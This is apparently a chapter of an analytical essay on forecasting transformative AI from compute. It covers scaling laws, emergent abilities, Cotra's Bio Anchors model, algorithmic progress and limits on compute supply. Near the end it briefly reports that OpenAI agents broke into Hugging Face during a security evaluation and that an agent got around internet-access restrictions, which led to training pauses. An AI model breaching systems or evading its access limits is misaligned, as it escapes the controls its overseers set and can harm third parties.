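The environment factor is the compute needed for the whole simulation divided by the compute needed for the nervous systems alone. The anchor is an upper bound if designers can reduce the compute by at least the product of the other two factors. Suppose including the environment multiplies the compute by a million and one attempt in a thousand succeeds. Designers would then have to be a billion times more efficient than natural selection. That is well within the range that Shulman and Bostrom consider possible, but they offer no way to check it.

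I think the bound probably holds, mostly because of what developers have achieved with neural networks. Networks trained on text have learned, without a simulated world, to write programs and answer difficult scientific questions, using about as much computation as Cotra attributes to a few seconds of evolution. The observer-selection effect does not weaken this evidence, because people would exist to ask the question whether or not such training worked. But this evidence comes from deep learning, so someone who relies on it has little need for evidence from animal evolution.

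Evolution by itself is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks no amount of computation could produce human-level intelligence, but it is much less useful for predicting when AI will get there. Grok-3, at about 10^29 effective FLOP, was 12 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor. If effective compute grew by half an order of magnitude a year, closing that gap would take 24 years, and Erdil's largest correction for luck would add another 12 years.

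## Whether more compute produces more capable systems

Every estimate of the compute requirement assumes that larger training runs produce more capable systems. This assumption combines three claims: that more compute lowers a model's prediction error, that lower prediction error makes the model better at useful tasks, and that a model good enough at those tasks could transform the economy or disempower people. "Scaling laws" support only the first claim, though writers sometimes cite them as support for all three.

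### The scaling law of 2020

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers, the kind of network behind most current language models. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. They measured each model's loss, which is its prediction error on text it had not seen. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. A model that typically gives the right token a probability of 5% has a loss of about 3.

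The losses fell close to three simple curves:

- *L* = (8.8 × 10^13 / *N*)^0.076, where the number of parameters *N* is the only limit
- *L* = (5.4 × 10^13 / *D*)^0.095, where the number of training tokens *D* is the only limit
- *L* = (2.7 × 10^28 / *C*)^0.050, where *C* is the training compute in FLOP, split in the best way between parameters and data

The compute curve held across eight orders of magnitude. Other design choices, such as how many layers the network had, mattered surprisingly little.

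The exponents are small, so returns diminish quickly. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^-0.05, a cut of about 11%. Dung expects compute to grow by ten orders of magnitude between 2025 and 2100, which would multiply the loss by 10^-0.5, or 0.32. A loss of 3 would fall to about 0.95, and the model would typically give the right token a probability of 39% instead of 5%.

That calculation ignores the error that no model can remove. Nobody can predict every next word, so the loss must level off above zero. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of levelling off in their data, but their formulas contradict one another at larger scales. Past about 10^24 FLOP, the compute curve gives a lower loss than the data curve allows. They concluded that the laws must break down at or before that point, which they could estimate only to within an order of magnitude.

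GPT-4's training run was probably more than 20 times larger than that, and GPT-4 was still much better than GPT-3. By then, though, researchers had changed their minds about how to use the compute.

### The correction of 2022

Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to use extra compute mostly to train bigger models. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that larger models learn more from each token, so they need fewer tokens to reach a given loss. This is why the advice favors model size even though Kaplan and colleagues' data exponent is larger than their parameter exponent, which would seem to favor adding data.

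Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, each by about 3.2 times when compute grows tenfold. They trace part of the difference from Kaplan and colleagues' result to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters and which developers normally reduce during a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same learning-rate schedule for every run, which made training on smaller amounts of data look less effective than it was. Many of their models were also very small, and the best-fitting curve bends slightly as models grow.

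Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, over four times as many. It outperformed Gopher on most tests.

Their fitted formula has a separate term for the error that no model can remove:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

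The 1.69 is the loss that comes from the unpredictability of the text itself. The second term is the error from having too few parameters, and the third from training on too little data. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla.

If a developer always splits compute in the best way, the removable part of the loss shrinks much faster than Kaplan's exponent suggests:

| Increase in compute | Loss remaining (Kaplan) | Removable loss remaining (Hoffmann) |
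|---|---|---|
| 10x | 89% | 70% |
| 1,000x | 71% | 35% |
| 10^10x | 32% | 3% |

Using ten orders of magnitude more compute than Chinchilla would remove about 97% of the removable loss but lower the total loss by only about 12%, to roughly 1.70. The effect of the same increase in compute can therefore seem large or small, depending on which loss an author quotes. Neither percentage measures how much more capable the model would be.

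The fitted numbers are also less certain than they look. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructs part of the data and challenges the published confidence intervals. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises treating a scaling law as a local description of the data, because the slope can differ between settings.

The correction affects Cotra's forecast too. Her scaling formula gives a transformative model about two data points per parameter, while Chinchilla used 20 tokens per parameter. If her model needed the same ratio, the neural-network anchors would rise modestly, by about one order of magnitude, which takes two years to cover at half an order of magnitude a year. The greater worry for forecasters is that the 2020 curve fitted its data very well but was still a poor guide, and developers followed it for about two years.

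### From lower error to better performance

Kaplan and colleagues left open whether further reductions in loss would improve performance on useful tasks. They compared the question to economic growth, where you can't tell from a smooth rise in total output which inventions caused it.

On average, lower loss and greater capability go together. Chinchilla's loss is less than 3% below Gopher's by the fitted formula, but Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, over seven percentage points more than Gopher. However, it did worse than Gopher in college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and a test about moral scenarios. Some of these differences may be noise, but a lower average loss does not guarantee improvement at everything.

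In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected cases in which performance did not follow the smooth curve. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition and similar arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then improved sharply. On MMLU, models trained with 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did much better.

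In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that researchers had produced these jumps by their choice of scoring rule. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the model gets credit only if every digit is right. If the digits are independent, steady progress on each digit looks like this:

| Chance that each digit is right | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong digits |
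|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 95% | 0.05 |

Someone who looks only at the middle column sees an ability appear from almost nowhere. Someone who counts wrong digits sees gradual improvement.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The jumps disappeared when they counted the wrong tokens in each answer. They also disappeared when the researchers kept the all-or-nothing scoring but used many more test questions, which showed that the small models got a few answers right. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tests used those two rules.

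Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They found that the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks fell while the scores stayed flat. But they thought scoring could not be the whole explanation, because sharp improvements also occurred on classification tasks, where an answer cannot be partly correct.

Later evidence partly supports them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on MMLU and a second exam stayed flat until the training loss fell below a threshold, and then rose. This pattern remained under two continuous measures, including the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. According to a review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all. Researchers have also seen sharp changes inside networks during single training runs, but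 they do not yet know which jumps in behaviour come from these changes.

Who is right matters less for a risk argument than one might expect. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, raises the question of whether an ability still counts as emergent if a finer measure shows steady progress. People affected by the ability may not care, because many important tasks are all-or-nothing. For example, one false step invalidates a proof, and a program that fails on its last line may be useless.

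If a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds in 0.6% of attempts. At 99% it succeeds in 37%, and at 99.9% in 90%. Forecasters could predict this jump only by measuring the reliability of each step and knowing how many steps the task has, and nobody knows either number for the task of disempowering humanity.

### A compute bound without the brain

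Scaling laws can also replace biology as the basis for estimating how much compute is needed. In *The Direct Approach* (2023), Barnett and Besiroglu of Epoch AI propose that a model whose writing nobody can tell apart from an expert's could do the expert's written work, so the compute needed to train such a model is an upper bound on the compute needed to automate that work.

The calculation starts from the removable loss, because it also measures how easy the model is to detect. When an ideal judge reads human text and asks whether a person or the model wrote it, each token provides, on average, an amount of evidence equal to the removable loss. The evidence adds up, so:

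tokens needed to identify the author = ln(odds the judge wants) / removable loss

Suppose the judge requires odds of 100 to 1, which have a natural logarithm of about 4.6. A 10,000-token scientific paper falls just short of that threshold if the model's removable loss is 4.6/10,000, or 0.00046, per token. By Hoffmann's formula, training a model to that loss takes about 3 × 10^41 FLOP, roughly the same as the evolution anchor.

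Human judges are far from ideal, and Barnett and Besiroglu adjust for this with a slowdown factor. The adjustment makes an enormous difference. The following figures use Hoffmann's formula and the same 10,000-token paper:

| Text a human judge needs, compared with an ideal judge | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| The same amount | 3 × 10^41 |
| 10 times as much | 9 × 10^34 |
| 100 times as much | 3 × 10^28 |

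The exponents matter almost as much. If the data exponent were 0.34 instead of 0.28 and nothing else changed, the first figure would fall by about four orders of magnitude.

The method doesn't rely on comparisons with biological nervous systems, and its key inputs are measurable. Researchers could test, for example, how much text people need to tell a model's writing from a human's. But the table covers about the same range as Cotra's anchors, and it extrapolates a formula fitted to training runs of less than 10^23 FLOP by more than five orders of magnitude. The method also assumes that writing a paper indistinguishable from a real one is equivalent to doing the research, although a real paper may depend on months of experiments and its text contains only the results.

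The bound could also be far too high. A model can be very useful without sounding exactly like a person, and other training methods might produce such a model with less compute than training it to imitate text.

### From "everything improves" to "scaling is enough"

Nobody has identified an important capacity that fails to improve with scale, and Dung infers from this that scaling will probably lead to AGI.

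People have often thought a system lacked some essential ingredient when it only lacked scale. Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, is a good example. Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance on it. GPT-3's developers suggested that the network's design might be the cause and proposed a different one. Google then trained PaLM with about eight times as much compute and without that redesign, and it beat chance.

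However, a capacity can improve with scale and then stop short of the level that AGI needs. Wei and colleagues warn of this themselves, and add that some abilities may never emerge, such as those needed for tasks very unlike anything in the training data. When they wrote, even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance on dozens of BIG-Bench tasks.

The effect of scale is also hard to isolate. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while GPT-3 and another Google model, LaMDA, did not, although both were larger and were trained with more compute. Better data or a better design probably explains PaLM's advantage. Between GPT-1 and GPT-4, developers increased compute and improved data and design at the same time, so the progress does not show what compute alone would have achieved.

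Researchers can report improvement only on the capacities they test, and they mostly test those that are quick to score. No standard test measures the ability to judge what to investigate for the next five years, for example, though that is an important capacity. Sarma and colleagues also note that models often reach the maximum scores on leading benchmarks within two years, and that test questions from many of these benchmarks have leaked into training data.

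Dung's appeal to the burden of proof does not close these gaps. It is fair to ask someone who claims that scaling will fail which capacity will be missing and why, but a person who is merely unsure has made no such claim. The best-supported hypothesis can also be unlikely. If scaling alone has a 40% chance of being enough and three rival hypotheses have 20% each, scaling is the most likely hypothesis, but there is still a 60% chance that it will not be enough.

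Dung also argues, more persuasively I think, that it would be a strange coincidence if progress stopped just before human level, given how far models have already come. The obvious objection is that models learn from human text, so we should expect progress to stop at human level. Dung answers that models process information faster than people and have larger working memories, so they could surpass people even when trained on human data. Developers can also train models on problems with checkable answers, where the reward does not depend on copying a person.

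Overall, his evidence makes it reasonable to expect further improvement from further scaling, and it makes AGI by 2100 plausible.

### Exponential inputs and linear gains

The philosopher David Thorstad is more pessimistic about the gains from more compute. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, he points out that exponential growth in hardware has often produced only linear gains in performance in areas such as chess and weather prediction. Kaplan's law shows a similar pattern, since each tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by slightly less than the one before.

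Thorstad's objection is strong against its target, the claim that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate. If each step of progress requires ten times as much compute as the one before, a system that makes AI research somewhat faster need not cause an intelligence explosion. The objection is much weaker against a timing premise like Dung's, which doesn't require an explosion. Linear progress would still reach the necessary level of capability eventually, as long as developers can keep paying for exponential growth in compute.

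The best reply is that whether progress is linear depends on the scale used to measure it. In chess, for example, a lead of 400 rating points means expected odds of about ten to one. A player who gains 400 points every decade improves linearly by rating, but their odds against a fixed opponent multiply by about ten every decade.

Two measures of recent AI progress rose between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, rose from 125.8 to 150 in Epoch AI's figures, or about 24 points. METR's 50% time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes to 214 minutes, or about 60-fold. METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. Across these models, progress was roughly linear on the index and exponential on the time horizon.

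A small improvement in reliability can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete, which helps to explain how this can happen. If a single mistake ruins the task, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of finishing 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of finishing 693 steps, ten times as many.

Progress has continued since GPT-5. Epoch AI gives GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, a score of 167 on its capabilities index, in line with the index's trend of 14 or 15 points a year. METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, but said in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its test suite has too few tasks that long.

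These results are evidence against the prediction that progress would stop soon after GPT-4. They do not show that compute caused the progress, because both measures track ability over time and developers changed much besides compute. They also provide little evidence about whether good performance on tests leads to power in the world, since most of METR's tasks, for example, involve no opponent.

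Experts seem to expect AI's effects to come long after its abilities. In a survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. The wording of the questions probably explains part of that 69-year gap, but the two milestones are still distinct.

### GPT-5 and training compute as a measure

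GPT-5 was a better model than GPT-4.5 but probably took less compute to train, which complicates using training FLOP to measure progress.

Epoch AI's September 2025 explanation is that OpenAI had found a better use for its compute. Reinforcement learning, which comes after a model has learned to predict text, had been a small part of training, so adding compute there brought large gains. OpenAI apparently focused on this stage with a smaller model instead of training another giant one.

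Such a shift can produce rapid progress for a while without much additional compute. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of a training run's compute, a developer can increase it a hundredfold and only double the total. Another hundredfold increase would make the doubled run about 50 times larger. Epoch AI therefore expected OpenAI's next generation to use more training compute again.

Reinforcement learning also trains models to reason at length before they answer. This takes more compute per question, which isn't counted in the training total. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ greatly in what they can do, and the same model can do better on a hard problem if it reasons for longer.

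Forecasters can account for this by treating the gains as better algorithms, which raise effective compute even when the number of FLOP falls. This is reasonable, but if we estimate a model's effective compute partly from how capable it is, the claim that more effective compute produces more capable models becomes partly true by definition, and GPT-5 could never have counted against it.

Whether a forecast has been tested can depend on what counts toward effective compute. Grok-3, at about 10^29 effective FLOP, fell well short of Cotra's median for the short-horizon anchor. If we also count post-training gains, at Anthropic's informal estimate of 3x a year from 2020 to 2025, the figure rises to about 2 × 10^31. That would put Grok-3 past the anchor's median, even though it did not transform the world.

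## Projecting the supply of compute, and how the 2020 projection fared

Cotra's 2020 model gave a median date of about 2052 for transformative AI. In 2025 a researcher put newer numbers into a later model of the same family and got about 2030. Much of the difference comes from how fast the supply of effective compute grows, especially from how fast algorithms improve, which Cotra had studied less than any other part of her model.

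### What effective compute is made of

Davidson's three factors of effective compute become four if we count the length of the training run separately:

effective compute = money spent on hardware × FLOP/s per dollar × length of the run × quality of the algorithms

Davidson counts the money spent on the training run. Renting the same chips for twice as long costs twice as much, so his spending figure already accounts for the run's length. Alexander lists length separately in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* because he counts what companies spend on chips and data centres, which they can use for shorter or longer runs.

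Training runs can't keep getting longer, though. A developer who wants the best possible model by a certain date can train for longer by starting earlier, but the run then uses older chips and algorithms. If chips and algorithms together improve by a factor of *G* each year, and the developer can't upgrade partway through, the best run length is 1/ln(*G*) years, or about 13 months if *G* is 2.5 and about five months if *G* is 10. In an Epoch AI discussion of AI in 2040, one speaker said that some runs already last a few months, and that longer runs had driven a big part of the growth in training compute.

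### What Cotra assumed in 2020

Cotra expected spending to rise quickly until 2025, when the largest training run would cost a billion dollars. After that, spending would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. She based this limit on earlier megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. US GDP was about $21 trillion in 2020. If it grew 3% a year, as she assumed, spending would reach the limit in about 2042.

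She extended recent trends in the price of computation, assuming that the price would halve every 2.5 years and level off after falling by about six orders of magnitude. She made no separate assumption about the length of runs.

Her assumption about algorithms rested mainly on one study of image classifiers. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained leading classifiers released between 2012 and 2019 until each performed as well as AlexNet, the best-known network of 2012. The 2019 network needed 1/44 as much computation as AlexNet. Across the six networks in the study, the computation required halved about every 16 months, so efficiency grew about 1.7x a year.

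Cotra made two other comparisons. Commercial software for a standard set of optimisation problems had halved its running time about every 13 months on fixed hardware. Christiano, her adviser, thought a 2013 study of six other fields was consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

Cotra then assumed slower progress than most of this evidence suggested, for two reasons. Researchers can work directly on improving their score on a narrow test, but they could not work directly on improving a transformative model that did not exist yet. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. These reasons are sensible, but Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and expected many readers to change her numbers.

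| Factor | Assumption | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | Doubles every 2 years from 2025, up to 1% of GDP | 1.4x |
| FLOP per dollar | Doubles every 2.5 years, up to about a millionfold | 1.3x |
| Algorithms | Compute requirement halves every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor | 1.2x to 1.4x |

Together these make effective compute grow 2.3x to 2.6x a year after 2025. Cotra also capped the total gain from algorithms by 2100 at a factor of 100 for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, 1,000 for the medium-horizon anchor and 100,000 for the evolution anchor.

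In its 2022 summary of the report, Epoch AI said it focused on compute partly because compute had grown by a factor of ten billion since 2010, while algorithmic efficiency had grown only 44-fold since 2012. The 44-fold figure came from the same study of image classifiers.

### The dates

Cotra's model gave a 10% probability of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. According to Epoch AI, she thought the model overestimated the probability of transformative AI by early dates, because it left out unforeseen obstacles such as regulation, and underestimated the probability by late dates, because researchers would by then have found other routes to it.

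In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave transformative AI a 15% probability by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. Her main reasons were a lower bar for what counts as transformative, the possibility that short-horizon training would be enough, and surprisingly fast progress in the field. The first two reduce the compute requirement but don't affect the supply.

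Davidson's 2023 model, whose median date for AGI is 2043, accounts for the work that AI systems do before AGI arrives. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he guesses that AGI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value. Systems between these two levels can speed up research on chips and algorithms, which shortens the time left until AGI.

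| Forecast | Central date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors report, 2020 | 2052 | Transformative AI |
| Cotra's own estimate, 2022 | 2040 | Transformative AI |
| Davidson's model, 2023 | 2043 | AGI |
| Davidson's model as updated by John Crox, 2025 | about 2030 | AI able to do all economic tasks |

The events differ, so the table overstates or understates some of the gaps by an unknown amount.

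### What happened to supply

Cotra's projection of physical compute was very accurate up to 2025. She expected a billion dollars to buy 4 × 10^26 FLOP in that year, and Grok-3 used about that much compute or slightly more.

Cotra's 2020 projection was much further off on algorithms. Crox's update, which Alexander summarises in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, used Epoch AI's estimates for the years after 2020 and its projections for the next few years. In these figures, physical training compute grows by 3.6x a year and algorithms improve by 3.0x a year, so effective compute grows by about 10.7x a year.

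Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6x in total. I suspect this is a slip, because it is the same number as the measured growth in physical compute alone. Cotra's own assumptions for the period after 2025 multiply to about 2.5x. He describes the distance that the forecast had to cover as twelve orders of magnitude, which would take this long at each rate:

| Growth in effective compute per year | Years for twelve orders of magnitude | Date, starting from 2020 |
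|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6x | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7x | 12 | 2032 |

The first row fits Cotra's median much better than the second. The match is partly luck, because her growth rate was not constant.

A slightly more careful sum shows which of her assumptions mattered most. Take the median requirement for the medium-horizon anchor, 3 × 10^34 FLOP, and start from 4 × 10^26 FLOP of physical compute in 2025. The table keeps Cotra's price trend and her limit on spending, and varies the other assumptions:

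| Improvement in algorithms per year, from 2020 | Growth in training compute per year, from 2025 | Date with Cotra's 1,000-fold limit on algorithms | Date without that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4x | 1.9x | 2044 | 2042 |
| 1.4x | 3.6x | 2044 | 2042 |
| 3x | 1.9x | 2044 | 2032 |
| 3x | 3.6x | 2044 | 2030 |

(This sum uses single values where Cotra used distributions, so it doesn't reproduce her 2052.)

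Faster growth in training compute makes little difference. It mostly brings forward the year when spending reaches 1% of GDP, from about 2042 to about 2031, after which falling prices and economic growth determine how fast compute grows. Faster algorithmic progress brings the date forward by ten years or more, but only if we also remove the thousandfold limit on its total gain. If the limit stays, progress reaches it sooner but gains no more overall.

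At 3x a year from 2020, algorithms would have improved a thousandfold by the spring of 2026, which is the most Cotra allowed for the medium-horizon anchor by 2100. Alexander says that correcting her estimate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought her forecast very close to current ones. The table supports him if the correction applies to both the annual rate and the limit on total improvement.

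Cotra assumed slower progress than the classifier study had found, but this explains only part of the error. At the study's rate of 1.7x a year, and without a limit, the date in the first row would be 2039. The remaining error of about seven years comes from the difference between 1.7x and 3x. Alexander argues that the study found a lower rate because matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already made the easiest gains. Later research found that measured progress can be ten times as fast on hard tasks as on easy ones.

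Crox's date of 2030 comes from both updated growth rates and a lower compute requirement, although Alexander's summary gives the impression that growth rates alone explain it. Updating only the growth rates moved the model's date from about 2040 to late 2034. Crox also cut the compute requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms. He based this cut of almost four orders of magnitude on his judgement, which he acknowledges is rough, that AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research.

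The revision from the 2040s to 2030 also depends partly on the faster growth continuing after 2025. If the 3x estimate is right, algorithms had improved by 2025 about 40 times more than projected under the medium-horizon anchor. If growth had then fallen back to Cotra's rates, this extra progress would have made the projected date only about four years earlier.

### Earlier warnings

Well before Crox's update, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's report rested mostly on one assumption, that Moore's law would continue. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If computation keeps getting cheaper indefinitely, even a very inefficient route to AI eventually becomes affordable, so the biology hardly matters to the forecast.

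Alexander replies in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that every forecast has background assumptions, and that given this one, the model is still useful for calculating a date. He also thinks AGI is on track to arrive before Moore's law breaks down. But nostalgebraist had also said, almost in passing, that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers, and this point turned out to be more important than the main objection.

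Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who had two more years of data than Cotra, correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. He also objected that her model was overconfident because it treated the price trend and algorithmic efficiency as fixed values instead of distributions that change over time.

In the table above, raising algorithmic progress from 1.4x to 3x a year, without a limit, moves the date by ten years. Lowering the compute requirement by a factor of about 10,000 would have the same effect. Cotra gave the requirement a distribution that spans many orders of magnitude, but her final probabilities did not reflect her uncertainty about the rate of algorithmic progress in the same way. The resulting probability for 2030 was 8%.

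### How fast do algorithms improve?

The 3x-per-year figure that corrected Cotra's is uncertain. Epoch AI attributes the improvement to new training techniques and better data. At that rate, the computation required halves about every seven and a half months.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports much faster progress. One of its estimates, the median across the trends it examines, is 16x a year. Its author expects about 20x over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

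These numbers measure catch-up progress, which is how quickly the resources needed to match an existing model's abilities shrink. Frontier progress is the extent to which better algorithms help developers build models that can do more than any existing one. Catching up is easier. For instance, a developer can train a small model on a large model's answers, which may bring the small model close to the large one without helping anyone surpass it.

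Applying the catch-up rate to the frontier gives absurd results. Five years at 20x a year is a gain of about three million times, so Grok-3 would have had more than 10^33 effective FLOP in 2025. Models in 2026 would have passed the median of the medium-horizon anchor.

Estimates built up from individual inventions are much lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* goes through known improvements to language models one at a time:

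- Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, save a factor of two or perhaps three.
- Five other changes, including better tokenizers and a different schedule for the learning rate, together save less than a factor of 1.5, according to measurements by Gundlach and colleagues.
- Tricks that those measurements left out might save another factor of two.

Multiplying the higher figures gives a ninefold improvement. At 3x a year that would take two years, but these changes appeared over a longer period. The list is incomplete (it treats techniques for handling long texts separately, for example), and Epoch AI's figure also includes gains from better data. Still, anyone who accepts the 3x figure should be able to say where the rest of the improvement comes from.

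An algorithm can also save a lot of computation at one scale and none at another. Transformers outperform older designs at the size of current language models, but not at very small sizes. Researchers who test an algorithm on small models may therefore miss most of its value, and those who compare large models from different years may credit algorithms with gains that came partly from scale.

These disagreements change the forecast by several years. If training compute grows by 1.9x a year and algorithmic progress has no limit, the same calculation as before gives a date of 2036 for algorithmic progress of 2x a year, 2032 for 3x and about 2030 for 5x. Anson Ho of Epoch AI writes that only a handful of people truly understand the significance of software progress, although many of the fiercest debates about AI depend on it.

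### Dung's ten orders of magnitude

Dung's argument needs far less growth than any of these forecasts predict. It requires ten orders of magnitude between 2025 and 2100, or about 1.36x a year (10^(10/75)). At MacAskill and Moorhouse's 4.5x a year, training runs would grow that much in about 15 years, by 2040.

Cotra's limits produce nearly the same total as Dung's projection. She allowed FLOP per dollar to rise from 4 × 10^17 to 10^24, which is 6.4 orders of magnitude. If spending on the largest run rises from $1 billion in 2025 to 1% of GDP in 2100, or about $2.2 trillion, that adds another 3.3. The total is 9.7, not counting improvements in algorithms. So ten orders of magnitude is close to the most that her assumptions allow for hardware and spending, however fast they grow at first.

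This also shows why it would be a mistake to extend the 4.5x trend to 2040. Hardware gets cheaper by about 1.3x a year, so most of the recent growth has come from spending more and training for longer. Under Cotra's limit, spending can grow by a little over three orders of magnitude after 2025, and at recent rates it would use up most of those orders of magnitude by about 2031.

After that, if prices fell at Cotra's rate and the economy grew by 3% a year, compute would grow by 1.36x a year, which is the average that Dung needs. His projection could therefore hold even if the AI boom ended early, but only if computation kept getting cheaper for most of the century.

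### What could end the trend

Forecasters have overestimated growth in training compute before. *AI and Compute*, an earlier OpenAI analysis, reported a trend that Epoch AI later found too steep, and there was evidence that the trend was already breaking down when OpenAI published it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that training runs can grow to 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, or about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, before they hit limits. Grok-3 used more than 20 times GPT-4's compute, which leaves room for less than a 500-fold increase. If training compute grows 3.6x a year, developers would reach the limit less than five years after Grok-3's release in 2025.

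According to Epoch AI's *Publications* list for November 2026, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's compute spending is growing by 4x a year and OpenAI's by 3x. If Anthropic's spending kept growing at this rate for two more years, it would reach about $640 billion a year, or roughly 2% of the US economy, all of which would have to come from customers or investors. This spending covers research and serving customers as well as training, so even a company that can afford the total may put only a small part of it into one training run.

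Epoch AI found that the power needs and hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputers had doubled every year. If that trend continued, the largest in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The largest AI data centre in Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, had a capacity of about 0.95 gigawatts. Developers can spread a training run over several sites, which makes power easier to find but requires fast connections between them.

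**Chips.** A leading developer's compute can grow faster than the world's supply of chips for a while if the developer takes a larger share. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Without any new chips, OpenAI's compute could grow seven- to tenfold at most. After that, it could grow only as fast as the world total. According to Epoch AI's chip sales data, total computing capacity grew 2.6x in a year, clearly less than 3.6x.

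New supply also takes longer to build now. Developers once rented small amounts of compute, then had to buy tens of thousands of chips, and now need new data centres and chip factories, which take years to build, to go further. Epoch AI expects these lead times to slow the growth of compute, because investors increase their commitments in steps. If each step is tenfold, compute grows by 10x a year when a step takes one year, but by only about 2.2x a year when it takes three.

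At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use about 800 trillion training tokens, nearly 600 times as many as Chinchilla used. Developers can reuse text, generate more of it with other models, or rely more on reinforcement learning. But according to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic indicated in early 2025 that they could sustain their pace of scaling reinforcement learning for only another year or two.

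Developers can also decide not to use the compute they have. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing for release, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says the company paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

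A longer pause came in September. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI had stopped an affected training run after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). OpenAI then said it would pause all other training that involved tool use for its most capable models. It also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

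These decisions had little effect on the supply of compute that forecasts project. At 10.7x a year, effective compute grows by less than 10% in two weeks. While a training run is stopped, builders can keep working on data centres and researchers on algorithms, so a developer may later recover some of the lost time. By 17 November, Epoch AI had tested a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch's own work.

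A pause of several years by all the leading developers could delay transformative AI even if the compute for it were affordable, and no one could have predicted such a pause from the growth rates in Cotra's or Davidson's model.

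## What extending a trend can and cannot justify

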